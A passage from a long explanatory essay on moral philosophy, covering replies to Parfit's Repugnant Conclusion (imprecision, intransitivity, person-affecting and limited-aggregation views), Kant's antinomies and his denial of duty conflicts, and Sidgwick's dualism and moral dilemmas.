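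If the range runs from 0 to 5, neither population is better, because their ranking reverses within the range. At a critical level of 0, Z scores 2,020 and A scores 1,000. At 5, Z scores −3,030 and A scores 950. This blocks the proof that Z is better than A, but most people believe that Z is worse, and the rule does not imply this. A range from 3 to 5 does make Z worse, but it also makes adding a thousand people at level 1 worse than adding one person at −50, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again.

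Broome objected that this rule doesn't explain why the comparison should be imprecise. In the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student has to choose between fighting in a war and staying at home to care for his mother. Plausibly, neither choice is better, because honour and love are different values that can't be weighed exactly against each other. But two populations of different sizes just contain more or less of the same value.

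In his last published solution, Parfit answers this by arguing that lives in A differ in kind from lives in Z. Lives in A contain art, science, deep friendships and other achievements, while lives in Z contain, in his example, muzak and potatoes. His Imprecise Lexical View combines two claims. Each additional life worth living is good, and its value does not shrink as the population grows. Yet the existence of enough people with a high quality of life is better than the existence of any number of people whose lives are much less good. "Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where no later letter can make up for a difference in the first.

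If goodness were a number, these claims would contradict each other, because a total that grows without limit eventually passes any fixed amount. Parfit answered that goodness is not a number. He thought that five minutes of ecstasy could not be exactly 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement, even if we knew all the facts.

Parfit used imprecision to answer the argument that goes from world A to world Z in many small steps, each to a much larger world where everyone is slightly worse off. Defenders of the argument say that each world is better than the one before, but Parfit said that each is at most imprecisely as good. When comparisons are imprecise, "not worse than" is not transitive, so a series of worlds, each not worse than the one before, can end in a world that is clearly worse than the first.

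Parfit found another case harder. Ten people have lives at welfare level 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds ten million people at 95, which surely makes things better. The second puts everyone at 99, so the original ten lose 2 units each and the ten million gain 4 each. If both changes are improvements, the same reasoning can be repeated down to Z, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit therefore had to deny that the second change makes things better. His reason was that the best lives become slightly worse. He admitted that this is implausible taken alone, but thought it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

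Arrhenius doubts that values conflict here, since the ten million people gain more of the best things in life than the ten lose. He also points to the roller-coaster version of Z, whose members suffer terribly but still enjoy the best things. Parfit ranks Z below A because Z lacks the best things in life, but that reason does not apply to the roller-coaster world. If the roller-coaster world is better than A, then so is a drab world of the same size in which everyone is slightly better off than on the roller coaster. Parfit did not discuss the roller-coaster version, so his defence against the drab version is incomplete.

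Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, gives the lexical idea an explicit rule and still calls it a total view. Welfare has two components, an important one, which might include knowledge and friendship, and a trivial one, which might include mild pleasures. We add up each component separately across people. If any advantage in the important component always decided the comparison, one excellent life would be better than any number of mediocre lives, which contain only trivial goods. Nebel finds that too extreme. He wants ten billion excellent lives, but not just one, to outrank any number of mediocre lives.

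This is impossible if every two populations are comparable. Suppose a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life. If adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the result, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent ones. Continuing in this way, ten quadrillion mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones. Nebel therefore gives up completeness. On his rule, population X is at least as good as Y if either of these holds:

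- X has more of the important component, by more than a fixed threshold Δ.
- X has at least as much of the important component, and either it also has at least as much of the trivial component, or its lead in the important component divided by its shortfall in the trivial one is greater than Δ/δ, where δ is a second threshold.

For example, each excellent life could count as 1 unit of the important component and each mediocre life as 1 unit of the trivial component, with Δ = 5 and δ = 50.

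| Excellent lives | Mediocre lives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | The excellent life is better |
| 1 | 20 | Neither is better |
| 1 | 1 trillion | Neither is better |
| 6 | 1 trillion | The excellent lives are better |

The drawback, shown in the third row, is that no number of mediocre lives is better than one excellent life. In a series of lives running from excellent to mediocre, there must also be a life that is only very slightly better than the next one, yet no number of lives like the next one is better than it. Nebel replies that this boundary is vague, just as it is vague where excellence ends, and that every theory has such boundaries. The total rule has one at zero, where an extra nanosecond of pleasure can turn a life not worth living into one worth living.

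Risk raises another problem. Suppose one charity is certain to provide as much mild pleasure as a million mediocre lives contain, while another has one chance in a thousand of bringing about ten excellent lives. If we compare expected amounts of each component, neither option is better, so a person may choose the long shot, even if its chance of success is one in a trillion. This seems too permissive, although Nebel prefers it to requiring the long shot.

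The approach also depends on a theory of what makes lives good, so it does not help hedonists who think that enough mild pleasure can always match a more intense one. Nebel has since come to doubt that one thing can be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another. Without such cases, his rule becomes the extreme version he was trying to avoid.

### Giving up transitivity

A more radical response keeps all three beliefs in the mere addition paradox and denies that "better than" is transitive, since the beliefs are inconsistent only if it is. As Pummer (2018) notes, Parfit was arguably the first to explore the step-by-step comparisons now called spectrum arguments, but he never used them against transitivity. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used them to argue against it.

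Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes an example from Rachels. Experience A is a year of excruciating agony. B is a hundred years of slightly less intense pain, C is ten thousand years of pain slightly less intense than B, and so on to Z, which is 10^50 years of mild pain. Each experience seems worse than the one before, because lasting a hundred times as long matters more than a slight drop in intensity. Many people also think that a year of agony is worse than any amount of mild pain. If all these judgments are right, each experience is worse than the one before, yet Z is less bad than A.

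Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the steps might never reach mild pain. If agony has intensity 100, mild pain has intensity 2, and each step halves the remaining distance, the intensities are 100, 51, 26.5, 14.25 and so on, always above 2. Carlson answers that we can make every step the same size without making the comparisons less plausible. People can probably distinguish only a finite number of intensities anyway.

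Temkin explains the cycle by arguing that an outcome's value depends on what we compare it with as well as what is in it, because the comparison affects which factors matter. *Reply to Horta* (Temkin 2014) calls this view "essentially comparative". When two pains are almost equally intense, we should trade intensity against duration. When one is torture and the other is a mosquito bite, no number of bites can add up to the torture. Oscar Horta had suggested that these two principles contradict each other. Temkin replies that they never give opposite verdicts on the same pair, because neither applies where the other does. The cycle is no more contradictory than John loving Mary and Mary loving Tim without John loving Tim.

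The usual objection is the money pump, which Huemer relied on. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Their Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 makes up for two ranks. If he starts as a full professor and each change of job costs $25, he pays to become an assistant professor, then an associate professor, then a full professor again. He ends up with the job he started with and $75 less.

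Mr S. can try to avoid this by looking ahead. If refusing an offer ends the trading, he will realise that becoming an associate professor leads straight back to being a full professor. He prefers being an assistant professor to that, so he stops there, having paid once for something he wanted. But the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a pump that works even on someone with foresight. The seller makes exactly three offers, coming back even after a refusal, and each time offers the job that Mr S. prefers to his current one. Mr S. will accept the last offer whatever job he has, so accepting the second leaves him one step further round the cycle than refusing it. He always prefers to be one step further on, so he accepts the second offer, and he accepts the first for the same reason. He therefore takes all three and loses his $75.

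Temkin's view allows a better reply. On his view, the value of an outcome can depend on which others are available, so preferences between pairs of jobs need not settle what Mr S. should do when he knows that all three are on offer. The seller can then no longer exploit those preferences, but the original comparisons also give Mr S. much less guidance. Horta complained that rejecting transitivity does not help anyone solve these problems. Temkin largely agrees, but he is looking for the truth about value, which may not be helpful. Huemer's argument about combining items from a cycle is harder to answer this way, because it concerns which combination is better, not what anyone would pay.

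There are also less drastic explanations of why the cycle seems right. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* argues that people use a similarity heuristic: when two pains are almost equally intense, they tend to ignore the difference in intensity and judge by duration. This mistake does no harm in a single comparison, but it becomes serious when repeated twenty-five times. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some steps in Parfit's series from A to Z are only "almost better", a relation that can form a cycle. They compare this to Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A although no single voter has all three preferences. Both accounts explain the appeal of every step without giving up transitivity, which is a reason to try them first.

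### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Another possibility is that the thousand extra people in A+ should not count in its favour. The philosopher Jan Narveson said he was in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. On the simplest version of this view, an outcome is better if it is better for people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. If the ten people in A already exist, adding a thousand more at level 1 makes no difference to them, but moving everyone to level 2 lowers the welfare of each of the ten by 98 units, so Z is worse than A.

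The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026) in *Utilitarianism*, thinks that counting merely possible people was a historical mistake, and he attributes it to Sidgwick. Bentham and Mill supported limiting population, and the reformer Francis Place took legal risks in the 1820s to spread information about contraception. On Quiggin's reading, they wanted policies to promote the welfare of existing people and of the children who would be born, but not of hypothetical people who could have raised the total. Quiggin thinks that later philosophers accepted Sidgwick's focus on the total largely because of his authoritative tone. He also blames Sidgwick for turning a theory of public policy into an impossibly demanding theory of personal conduct.

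In the comments on the post, the philosopher Chris Bertram raised the non-identity problem. Our choices affect when people meet and have children, and therefore who is born, so there is no fixed group of "children who will actually be born" for a policy to benefit. Suppose a thousand people now alive have a welfare level of 50. If they conserve resources, a thousand people will live at 80 in the next century. If they use the resources up, they will rise to 51, but a thousand different people will live at 30 in the next century. Nobody in the next century exists under both policies. If only people who will exist anyway count, using up the resources is better, because it gives everyone who counts one more unit. This is very hard to believe, which is why Parfit wanted Theory X to deal with the non-identity problem as well as the Repugnant Conclusion.

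Quiggin replied that a couple deciding whether to have a child should compare the family with the child, counting everyone equally, and the family without the child, counting only the people in it. Suppose four people are at 50, and a fifth would be at 45 while reducing the others to 48. Total welfare would rise from 200 to 237, but everyone would be worse off than the four are now, so Quiggin would advise against it. He had concluded in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (John Q 2023) that we should maximise average welfare. This avoids the non-identity problem, since conserving gives an average of 65 and using up the resources gives 40.5. But it does so by counting whoever exists in each outcome, so it no longer relies on the idea that only certain people matter, and the average rule's own problems return.

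Bertram called the restriction "ad hoc jiggery pokery". Quiggin was unmoved because he thinks the search for a precise ethical theory without limits on its scope is bound to fail. He gives up on a general Theory X to keep a sensible policy for families and governments.

A different version compares two outcomes only by their effects on people who exist in both. Sakamoto (2024) explains in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* that Temkin showed this leads to a cycle. A dash means that the person never exists.

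| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 1 | – |
| V | 1 | – | 2 |
| W | – | 2 | 1 |

Only Ann exists in both U and V, and she is better off in U. Only Carol exists in both V and W, and she is better off in V. Only Bob exists in both W and U, and he is better off in W. So U is better than V, V is better than W, and W is better than U.

Each of these verdicts rests on one person, so we might require that more people gain. Sakamoto proves that cycles remain even if one outcome is better than another only when all but one of the possible people gain and the remaining person does not exist in one of the two outcomes. With three people, consider the outcomes (5, 3, 1), (4, 2, –), (3, 1, 5), (2, –, 4), (1, 5, 3) and (–, 4, 2), where a dash means that the person does not exist. Each outcome is worse than the one before it for two of the three people, and the first is worse than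 the last for two of them. Anyone who compares populations in this way has to give up transitivity too.

### Adding up only comparable claims

Someone can share Rawls's worry about small gains outweighing a great loss and still accept some adding. We should surely save a million people from paralysis rather than one person from death. Views called limited aggregation therefore let smaller claims add up against a larger one, but only if the smaller claims are serious enough to be relevant to it.

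Suppose a death counts for 1,000, a serious injury for 100 and a headache for 10, and a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the claim it competes with. Twenty serious injuries total 2,000, so they outweigh one death. Three hundred headaches total 3,000, so they outweigh the twenty injuries. But a headache is only a hundredth as serious as a death, so the headaches are irrelevant and the death outweighs them, which completes a cycle. Someone who thinks headaches are irrelevant to serious injuries can avoid this cycle, but adding broken fingers and other harms in between usually creates another.

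Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes a more modest version. If one person has a much stronger claim than anyone whose interests conflict with theirs, we ought to help that person. Otherwise we ought to bring about the best outcome, which may well be the one with the greatest total. This view is about what we ought to do and doesn't change how outcomes are ranked. It can forbid sacrificing one person to prevent many headaches, but it cannot by itself show that Z is worse than A when the two contain different people and nobody loses anything.

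Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough headaches can together outweigh a life. A lower national speed limit would save lives but slow millions of drivers down a little, and most people do not think we are obliged to introduce one. A supporter of limited aggregation can reply that each driver accepts a tiny risk for their own convenience, so nobody is sacrificed. But if enough people drive, some of them will almost certainly die. Rüger argues that we should consider the complaints people are likely to end up with as well as each person's prospects beforehand, which makes this reply harder to defend.

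The difficulty is not specific to any one version. In 2010 the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved that, under fairly weak conditions including transitivity, every ranking allows at least one of two "tyrannies". Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains to enough well-off people justify an enormous loss to someone badly off, as the total rule allows. Under the tyranny of non-aggregation, a tiny gain to one badly off person justifies enormous losses to any number of better-off people, as happens with a rule that always favours the worst-off person.

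A simplified version of the problem uses a scale of harms from death down to a headache, each slightly less serious than the last. If any number of harms at one point on the scale can be outweighed by enough harms at the next point down, transitivity implies that enough headaches outweigh a death. A transitive ranking that compares every pair of outcomes can avoid this only if, at some point on the scale, some number of people suffering one harm outweighs any number suffering a slightly less serious one.

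## What Kant's antinomies are and how he resolved them

Total utilitarians and their rivals disagree about which of several conflicting beliefs about populations to give up. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) used the word "antinomy" for a conflict in which each side seems able to prove its case. His *Critique of Pure Reason*, first published in 1781, contains four antinomies, all about the world as a whole. Kant thought that these conflicts arise from a mistaken assumption shared by both sides, not from a contradiction in the world. He believed he had found this mistake and that identifying it ends the conflicts.

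### Why reason leads to antinomies

Kant used "reason" to mean our ability to bring what we know under more and more general principles. He called a thing "conditioned" if it depends on something else, which he called its condition. An event depends on its cause, a body on its parts, and today on yesterday. These conditions usually depend on something further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics*, someone who wants a complete explanation is looking for the "unconditioned", something that depends on nothing else.

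Kant accepted the advice to keep looking for further conditions. The trouble comes from a principle that is easy to confuse with that advice, namely that if something conditioned exists, the complete series of its conditions exists too. A complete series could have a first member that depends on nothing, or it could go back without end, so that each member depends on an earlier one and only the whole series depends on nothing.

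If the world had a beginning, we want to know what came before it, and if it had none, nobody could ever trace the whole of the past. This difficulty arises only for the past, because today depends on earlier times but not on later ones. Kant therefore thought we can't avoid asking whether there was a first moment, but have no similar need to ask whether there will be a last one.

He stated each antinomy as a thesis and an antithesis.

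| Antinomy | Thesis | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|
| First | The world has a beginning in time and limits in space. | The world has no beginning and no limits in space. |
| Second | Every composite substance consists of simple parts. | Nothing simple exists anywhere in the world. |
| Third | Some causation is free, in addition to causation by laws of nature. | There is no freedom, and everything happens by laws of nature. |
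| Fourth | An absolutely necessary being exists, as part of the world or as its cause. | No absolutely necessary being exists, in the world or outside it. |

Explanation can come to an end under all the theses, but never under the antitheses, which keep to the kinds of things we could experience.

### The first antinomy, step by step

Kant's argument that the world has a beginning in time goes as follows.

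1. Suppose that the world has no beginning.
2. Then an infinite series of states of the world, one after another, has passed before the present moment.
3. A series is infinite only if nobody could ever complete it by going through its members one at a time.
4. But the series of past states is complete, because it has reached the present.
5. This is a contradiction, so the world has a beginning.

The argument on the other side is just as short.

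1. Suppose that the world has a beginning.
2. When something begins, there is an earlier time at which it does not exist. Before the world began, then, there was only empty time.
3. Every moment of empty time is exactly like every other, so no moment contains anything that could make the world begin then.
4. Nothing can therefore come into existence in empty time.
5. So the world has no beginning, although many things within the world do.

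The arguments about space are similar. The thesis is that the world is finite in extent, because we could think of an infinite world as a whole only by adding up its parts one by one, which would take an infinite time. The antithesis is that the world is infinite in extent, because a finite world would have to be related to the empty space around it. Kant argued that empty space is not an object, so this would be a relation to nothing.

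Each side assumes the opposite claim, derives something impossible from it, and concludes that its own claim must be true. Kant compared the dispute to a battlefield on which whoever is allowed to attack always wins. This kind of proof works only if the two claims are the only options, and Kant went on to look for the mistake in that assumption.

Philosophers have also questioned Kant's proofs. Bertrand Russell objected to the argument for a beginning. He said that an infinite series cannot be completed in a finite time, but a world without a beginning has had an infinite time. Some followers of Leibniz replied to the argument against a beginning by saying that the world could have a limit without any empty time before it. Kant agreed that empty space and time do not exist on their own, but he thought that anyone who speaks of the world's beginning in the ordinary sense has to assume an empty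 time before it. This reply is less convincing if time itself could have had a first moment. If either proof fails, Kant has no conflict to resolve, and we can accept the side whose proof survives.

### How both sides can be false

In *The Antinomy of Pure Reason*, the chapter on these conflicts, Kant explains his solution with an example about smells. Suppose one person says that a body smells good and another says that it smells bad. Both are wrong if the body has no smell. The first claim and its denial, "it is not the case that this body smells good", cannot both be false. But "it smells bad" is a stronger claim than the denial, because it requires the body to have a smell.

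"The world is infinite" and "the world is finite" are opposed in the same way. Both assume that the world has a total size. If it has none, both are false, so no contradiction arises. Kant called this kind of opposition dialectical, to distinguish it from a real contradiction.

Kant thought that the world has no total size because of a doctrine he called transcendental idealism. According to this doctrine, the things we find in space and time are appearances, or things as beings like us can experience them. Space and time are forms of our perception and do not belong to things as they are in themselves. Kant denied that this turns the world into a dream. There may well be inhabitants of the moon whom nobody has ever seen, he wrote, but this means only that we might encounter them as our experience extends further.

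The past has the same status. We can always trace events and their causes further back, but the past is not a finished collection. Kant's example is a person's ancestors. For every ancestor we should look for earlier ones, but we may not assume in advance that infinitely many already exist. He therefore said that the search goes on indefinitely, rather than that it goes back to infinity.

The second antinomy has a similar solution. We can keep dividing a body forever, but it does not already consist of infinitely many parts, because the parts come about only through the division. It does not consist of simple parts either, because the division never reaches any.

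Kant traced the conflict to one argument on which both sides rely:

- If something conditioned exists, the complete series of its conditions exists.
- The things we perceive are conditioned.
- So the complete series of their conditions exists.

The first premise holds for things in themselves, but the second is about appearances. For appearances, it follows only that we can always look for a further condition. Because the argument uses "conditioned" in two senses, it does not prove its conclusion.

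Kant also used the antinomy as evidence for transcendental idealism. If the world were a whole that existed in itself, it would be either finite or infinite. The two proofs show that it is neither, so it is not such a whole. Opponents can reply by finding a flaw in one of the proofs, as Russell tried to do, or by finding some other reason why the question of the world's size has no answer. Kant's resolution of the antinomies depends on idealism, but his case for idealism does not depend entirely on the antinomies, because he gave a separate argument for it earlier in the book.

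### Freedom and natural causation

Kant called the first two antinomies "mathematical" because they concern size and division. Here a condition is always the same kind of thing as what depends on it. For example, a part of a body is also a body, and an earlier time is also a time. He called the other two "dynamical" because they concern what causes things and why they exist. A cause need not be the same kind of thing as its effect. So something outside the series of appearances may be the condition of something within it, and then both sides may be right.

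In the third antinomy, the argument for freedom starts by assuming that only natural causes exist. Every cause is then an event with an earlier cause, so there is no first cause. But the law of nature requires a sufficient cause for everything that happens, and Kant argued that a series without a first cause never provides one. The argument against freedom is that a free beginning would not follow from anything before it, so it would break the law that every event has a cause, and our experience would no longer be unified.

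Kant answered that the same action can be free in one respect and caused in another. As an appearance, a person has what Kant called an "empirical character". If we could investigate it completely, we could predict everything the person does. But the person is also a thing in itself, with an "intelligible character" that does not exist in time. Nothing earlier causes this character, and the empirical character expresses it.

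Kant's example is a malicious lie that causes confusion in society. We can explain the lie by the liar's bad education, bad company and shameless temperament, and believe that these causes fully determined it. We still blame the liar, as if he had begun an entirely new series of events. Kant writes that "in the moment when he utters the lie, the guilt is entirely his". We explain the lie as an event in nature, but we blame the liar because reason could and should have made him act otherwise.

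Kant claimed to have shown only that freedom does not conflict with natural causation, not that anyone is free or even that freedom is really possible. He admitted that we never know how much of a person's conduct comes from freedom and how much from a lucky or unlucky nature, so no judgement of blame can be perfectly just. He also thought that nobody could explain why a person's intelligible character produces the particular actions it does. This leaves his solution obscure where it is most open to criticism. The liar could have told the truth only in the sense that a different timeless character would have produced a different history, and it is hard to see how the liar could have had any control over that.

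Kant resolved the fourth antinomy in the same way. Everything in the world may depend on something else, while a necessary being outside the world may ground the whole series. He did not claim to have proved that such a being exists.

Even in these two cases, Kant did not accept a contradiction. The thesis and antithesis can both be true only if each is limited to its own domain. Some later philosophers hold that certain contradictions are true even without this limit. The thesis of the fourth antinomy also has to change, because its proof places the necessary being inside the world of time, while Kant's solution places it outside.

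### What remains after the solution

The antinomies still look convincing after we solve them. Kant thought the illusion comes from the way we reason, so it "can never be eradicated", although we can stop it from misleading us. Elsewhere in the book, he compared it to the moon, which looks larger near the horizon even to an astronomer who knows it is not.

Kant also kept the idea of a complete series, but gave it a different use. He distinguished "constitutive" principles, which describe objects, from "regulative" ones, which guide how we investigate them. He rejected the constitutive principle that the complete series of causes exists, as a claim about the world we experience, but kept the regulative principle that we should never treat any cause we find as the last one. This principle guides inquiry towards a goal we will never reach, without implying that the complete series exists. The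 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant was unclear about how much we need such ideas, sometimes treating them as useful guides for organising what we know and sometimes as necessary for gaining knowledge at all.

Kant believed that these conflicts do us good. He warned against responding to an antinomy by giving up on reason in despair, or by stubbornly defending one side and refusing to hear the other. He recommended letting both sides argue freely to find the misunderstanding between them, just as legislators learn about defects in their laws by watching where judges get into difficulty. He called this the sceptical method and distinguished it from scepticism because it aims at certainty.

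In 1781 Kant thought that only the philosophy of what lies beyond experience needed this method. The *Critique of Pure Reason* explains that moral philosophy can present its principles in concrete cases and so avoid misunderstandings caused by abstraction. Seven years later he had at least partly changed his mind. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he wrote that reason in its practical use is "not a whit better off" and presented another antinomy.

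### The antinomy of practical reason

Practical reason is reason applied to what we should do. Kant thought that it also looks for something complete, which he called the highest good. Virtue is the supreme good because it makes a person worthy of happiness, but it is not the whole good. An impartial judge with the power to provide happiness would not want someone who needs and deserves it to go without. The highest good for a whole world is therefore happiness in exact proportion to virtue. This differs from a sum of welfare because happiness counts as fully good only when the person deserves it.

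The difficulty is how virtue and happiness could be connected. The Stoics and Epicureans of ancient Greece treated them as one thing. For the Stoics, being aware of one's own virtue was happiness, while for the Epicureans, virtue was knowing how to become happy. Kant rejected both views because the pursuit of virtue and the pursuit of happiness often restrict each other in the same person. One must therefore cause the other, and both possibilities seem to fail:

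- The desire for happiness cannot make people virtuous, because on Kant's view an action done for the sake of one's own happiness has no moral worth.
- Virtue cannot be relied on to make people happy, because success in the world depends on knowing the laws of nature and having the power to use them, and not on good intentions.

Kant held that the moral law commands us to promote the highest good. He argued that if the highest good is impossible, the law directs us to an imaginary goal and must itself be false.

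In his solution, Kant calls the claim that the pursuit of happiness produces virtue "absolutely false", but he holds that the claim that virtue produces happiness is false only if the world of the senses is the only world we belong to. As in the third antinomy, we can also think of ourselves as belonging to a world beyond the senses, so virtue might lead to happiness through an intelligent author of nature.

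The solution leads Kant to two "postulates", by which he means claims about what exists that we cannot prove but that are inseparable from a moral law we have to accept. One is the immortality of the soul. The highest good requires a will that agrees completely with the moral law, which no human being achieves at any moment of life. We can only make endless progress towards it, and endless progress requires endless existence. The other postulate is the existence of God, who could bring happiness into line with virtue when nature by itself does not. Kant called accepting these claims faith, not knowledge. He denied both that anyone has a duty to believe them and that moral obligation depends on them. He also thought the moral law shows us that we are free, which the earlier book had left open.

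A critic can accept the problem but reject the postulates. Doctors can have a duty to fight disease even if nobody will ever eliminate it. Similarly, a duty to promote the highest good might require only that we can bring the world closer to it, which is possible without God or immortality.

Scholars also disagree about whether this is an antinomy at all. Lewis White Beck, a well-known commentator on the book, doubted that it is one in the strict sense. His doubt is understandable, because the two claims are not a thesis and its denial, and Kant gives reasons for rejecting both rather than a convincing proof of each. Two other claims in his argument conflict more clearly. The first is that the highest good must be possible, because morality commands us to promote it. The second is that it is impossible, because nothing in nature connects happiness with virtue. Put like this, the problem looks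 much like the third antinomy, because we can accept the second claim as true of nature alone and still accept the first.

*The Antinomies of Practical Reason* finds a second antinomy in the same book. It argues that the whole first half concerns the conflict between freedom and determinism, and asks what this adds to the earlier treatment and how transcendental idealism helps with the highest good. The last question is a good one, because idealism at most makes room for a world beyond the senses, and without God that world need not connect virtue with happiness.

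### Conflicts of duty

Kant discussed a different kind of moral conflict in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:224). In a moral dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Kant held that there are no moral dilemmas. A duty is a morally necessary action, and two opposed rules cannot both be necessary at the same time. If it is my duty to follow one of them, following the other is not my duty, and is even contrary to it.

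According to Kant, conflicts arise between grounds of obligation, which are considerations that would make an action a duty if nothing stronger opposed them. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and on the way you find an injured stranger. The promise is a ground for going to lunch, and the injury is a ground for staying to help. If the injury is the stronger ground, your only duty is to help. Kant's formula was that the stronger ground wins, not the stronger duty.

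Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas*, concludes that this passage, Kant's only explicit published discussion of the subject, leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. He thinks the conflicts arise only among ethical duties, as opposed to duties that a legal system could enforce. He also thinks the losing ground is not a mistake. The person in the example is right that the promise counts in favour of going to lunch, even though it does not settle what to do.

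Others read Kant as more open to conflict. *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (Cato Unbound, 2016) disputes White's view that Kantian duties often conflict and that an imperfect duty can sometimes outweigh a perfect one. A perfect duty, such as not making a false promise, leaves no choice about when to fulfil it, while an imperfect duty, such as helping others, leaves some. White cites 6:224 in support, but his critic finds no basis for the view in Kant's texts. Part of the disagreement is about words, since White agrees with Kant that the stronger ground should settle a conflict. They also disagree about whether a ground for helping someone can ever be stronger than a perfect duty. Kant's rule does not answer this, because he says very little about what makes one ground stronger than another.

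Kant's argument against dilemmas also relies on his definition of duty as strict necessity. Someone who thinks an obligatory action need not be strictly necessary can accept that two necessities never conflict and still believe that two obligations sometimes do.

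## The case for accepting some moral contradictions as irreducible

Kant resolved his antinomies by finding a mistake behind them, and he denied that duties ever conflict. Other philosophers think that some moral conflicts will remain however carefully we reason. Sidgwick found no way within ethics to resolve the conflict between pursuing one's own happiness and pursuing everyone's. Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that someone can have two obligations and be unable to meet both. A few logicians go further and hold that some moral contradictions are true.

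### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

Suppose you can give up 5 units of happiness so that a stranger gains 8. Under utilitarianism, you should do it, because total happiness rises by 3. Under rational egoism, the view that it is reasonable for each person to put their own happiness first, you should not. Sidgwick found both principles undeniable and called the conflict between them the "Dualism of the Practical Reason".

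In notes that his editor added to *The Methods of Ethics* after his death, Sidgwick (1907) describes how he reached this view. He began as a follower of Mill, but Mill gave him no good reason to sacrifice his own happiness for the general happiness. Kant's principle that we should act only on a maxim we could will to be a universal law did not settle the matter, because an egoist can accept it and agree that everyone else in his position would also be right to put their own happiness first. Sidgwick concluded that the rationality of self-regard was "as undeniable as the rationality of self-sacrifice". He found support in Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, who held that self-love and conscience both have authority over us.

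Duty and self-interest usually coincide. At the end of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick wrote that unless something guarantees that they always do, we must admit "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in our apparent intuitions about reasonable conduct. He didn't think this would make it reasonable to abandon morality. People would still feel sympathy, and reason would still support duty whenever duty agreed with self-interest. But where the two conflicted, reason would no longer move us either way, and the stronger of our non-rational impulses would decide.

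Sidgwick's possible remedy was a moral order in the universe. If God rewarded people enough for doing their duty, promoting the general happiness would always be in their interest. He added that the order need not involve a God, since Buddhists attribute such rewards to an impersonal law. The idea resembles Kant's postulate of a God who brings happiness into line with virtue, but Sidgwick asked only that doing one's duty be in one's interest, not that happiness match desert. He also rejected Kant's recommendation to believe in God for practical purposes, saying he could imagine doing so only as a lapse into irrationality, in "a violent access of philosophic despair". However, he allowed that if science also rests on assumptions that we accept only because our beliefs would not fit together without them, it is harder to reject a similar assumption in ethics.

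Sidgwick therefore did not accept the contradiction as a truth about morality. He thought it would make the intuitions behind it look illusory. There may also be no contradiction. Barta (2020), in *Indeterminate Dualism Against Repugnance*, discusses a reading by the philosopher David Phillips on which egoism and utilitarianism each make an action permissible but not compulsory, so you may keep your 5 units or give them up.

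Barta uses this reading against the Repugnant Conclusion. A parent may have another child if that raises total welfare, or decline if it would lower their own, so nobody is obliged to make their own life worse for the sake of a larger population. This doesn't help with the original problem, because someone choosing between two populations of strangers has nothing of their own at stake. Egoism then provides no reason to choose either population, and Z is still better under the total rule. Z could also be better than A even if nobody were obliged to bring it about.

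### Obligations that cannot both be met

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. If she refuses, both will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* contrasts her case with one from Plato, in which a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. The man should not return it, because the duty to prevent harm overrides the duty to return what he borrowed. But Sophie's two obligations come from the same moral rule, so neither overrides the other.

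Two conflicting obligations do not by themselves form a contradiction. A contradiction would require both that Sophie ought to save this child and that it is not the case that she ought to save this child, and the conflict alone does not imply the second claim. In a 1980 paper, Marcus proposed that rules are consistent if there is at least one possible world where people could obey all of them, whatever circumstances arose. The rule that we should keep our promises passes this test even if two promises conflict today, because in some possible world no promises ever conflict.

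*Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen 2011) gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same time. Her two promises lead to a contradiction if we add two principles about obligation.

1. Mary ought to be at the airport at seven, and she ought to be at the gym at seven.
2. She cannot be at both.
3. If someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. So Mary ought to be at both.
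4. If someone ought to do something, they can do it. So it is not the case that Mary ought to be at both.

Williams and Bas van Fraassen reject agglomeration, the rule in step 3. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg reject "ought implies can", the principle in step 4. Opponents of dilemmas, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, deny that Mary has both obligations. Marcus's definition does not block the argument, because all four steps are about the actual world, in which Mary cannot keep both promises. Anyone who relies on the definition must still reject one of the principles.

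Williams (1965), in *Ethical Consistency*, gave up agglomeration because it misdescribes what people in a conflict believe. Mary thinks that she ought to be in each of two places, and she could get to either, but she doesn't think that she ought to be in both at once. Williams also argued that these conflicts come from the facts, not from logic. In Greek legend, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter so that a goddess will let his fleet sail for Troy. He seems to have contradictory obligations, to kill her and not to kill her. Williams redescribed them as an obligation to further the expedition and an obligation not to kill, which Agamemnon could have met together if no goddess had been delaying the fleet. Fives (2024) explains that, in Williams's later work, the attempt to rule out such conflicts by combining agglomeration with "ought implies can" belongs to a particular conception of morality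 that Williams called the morality system.

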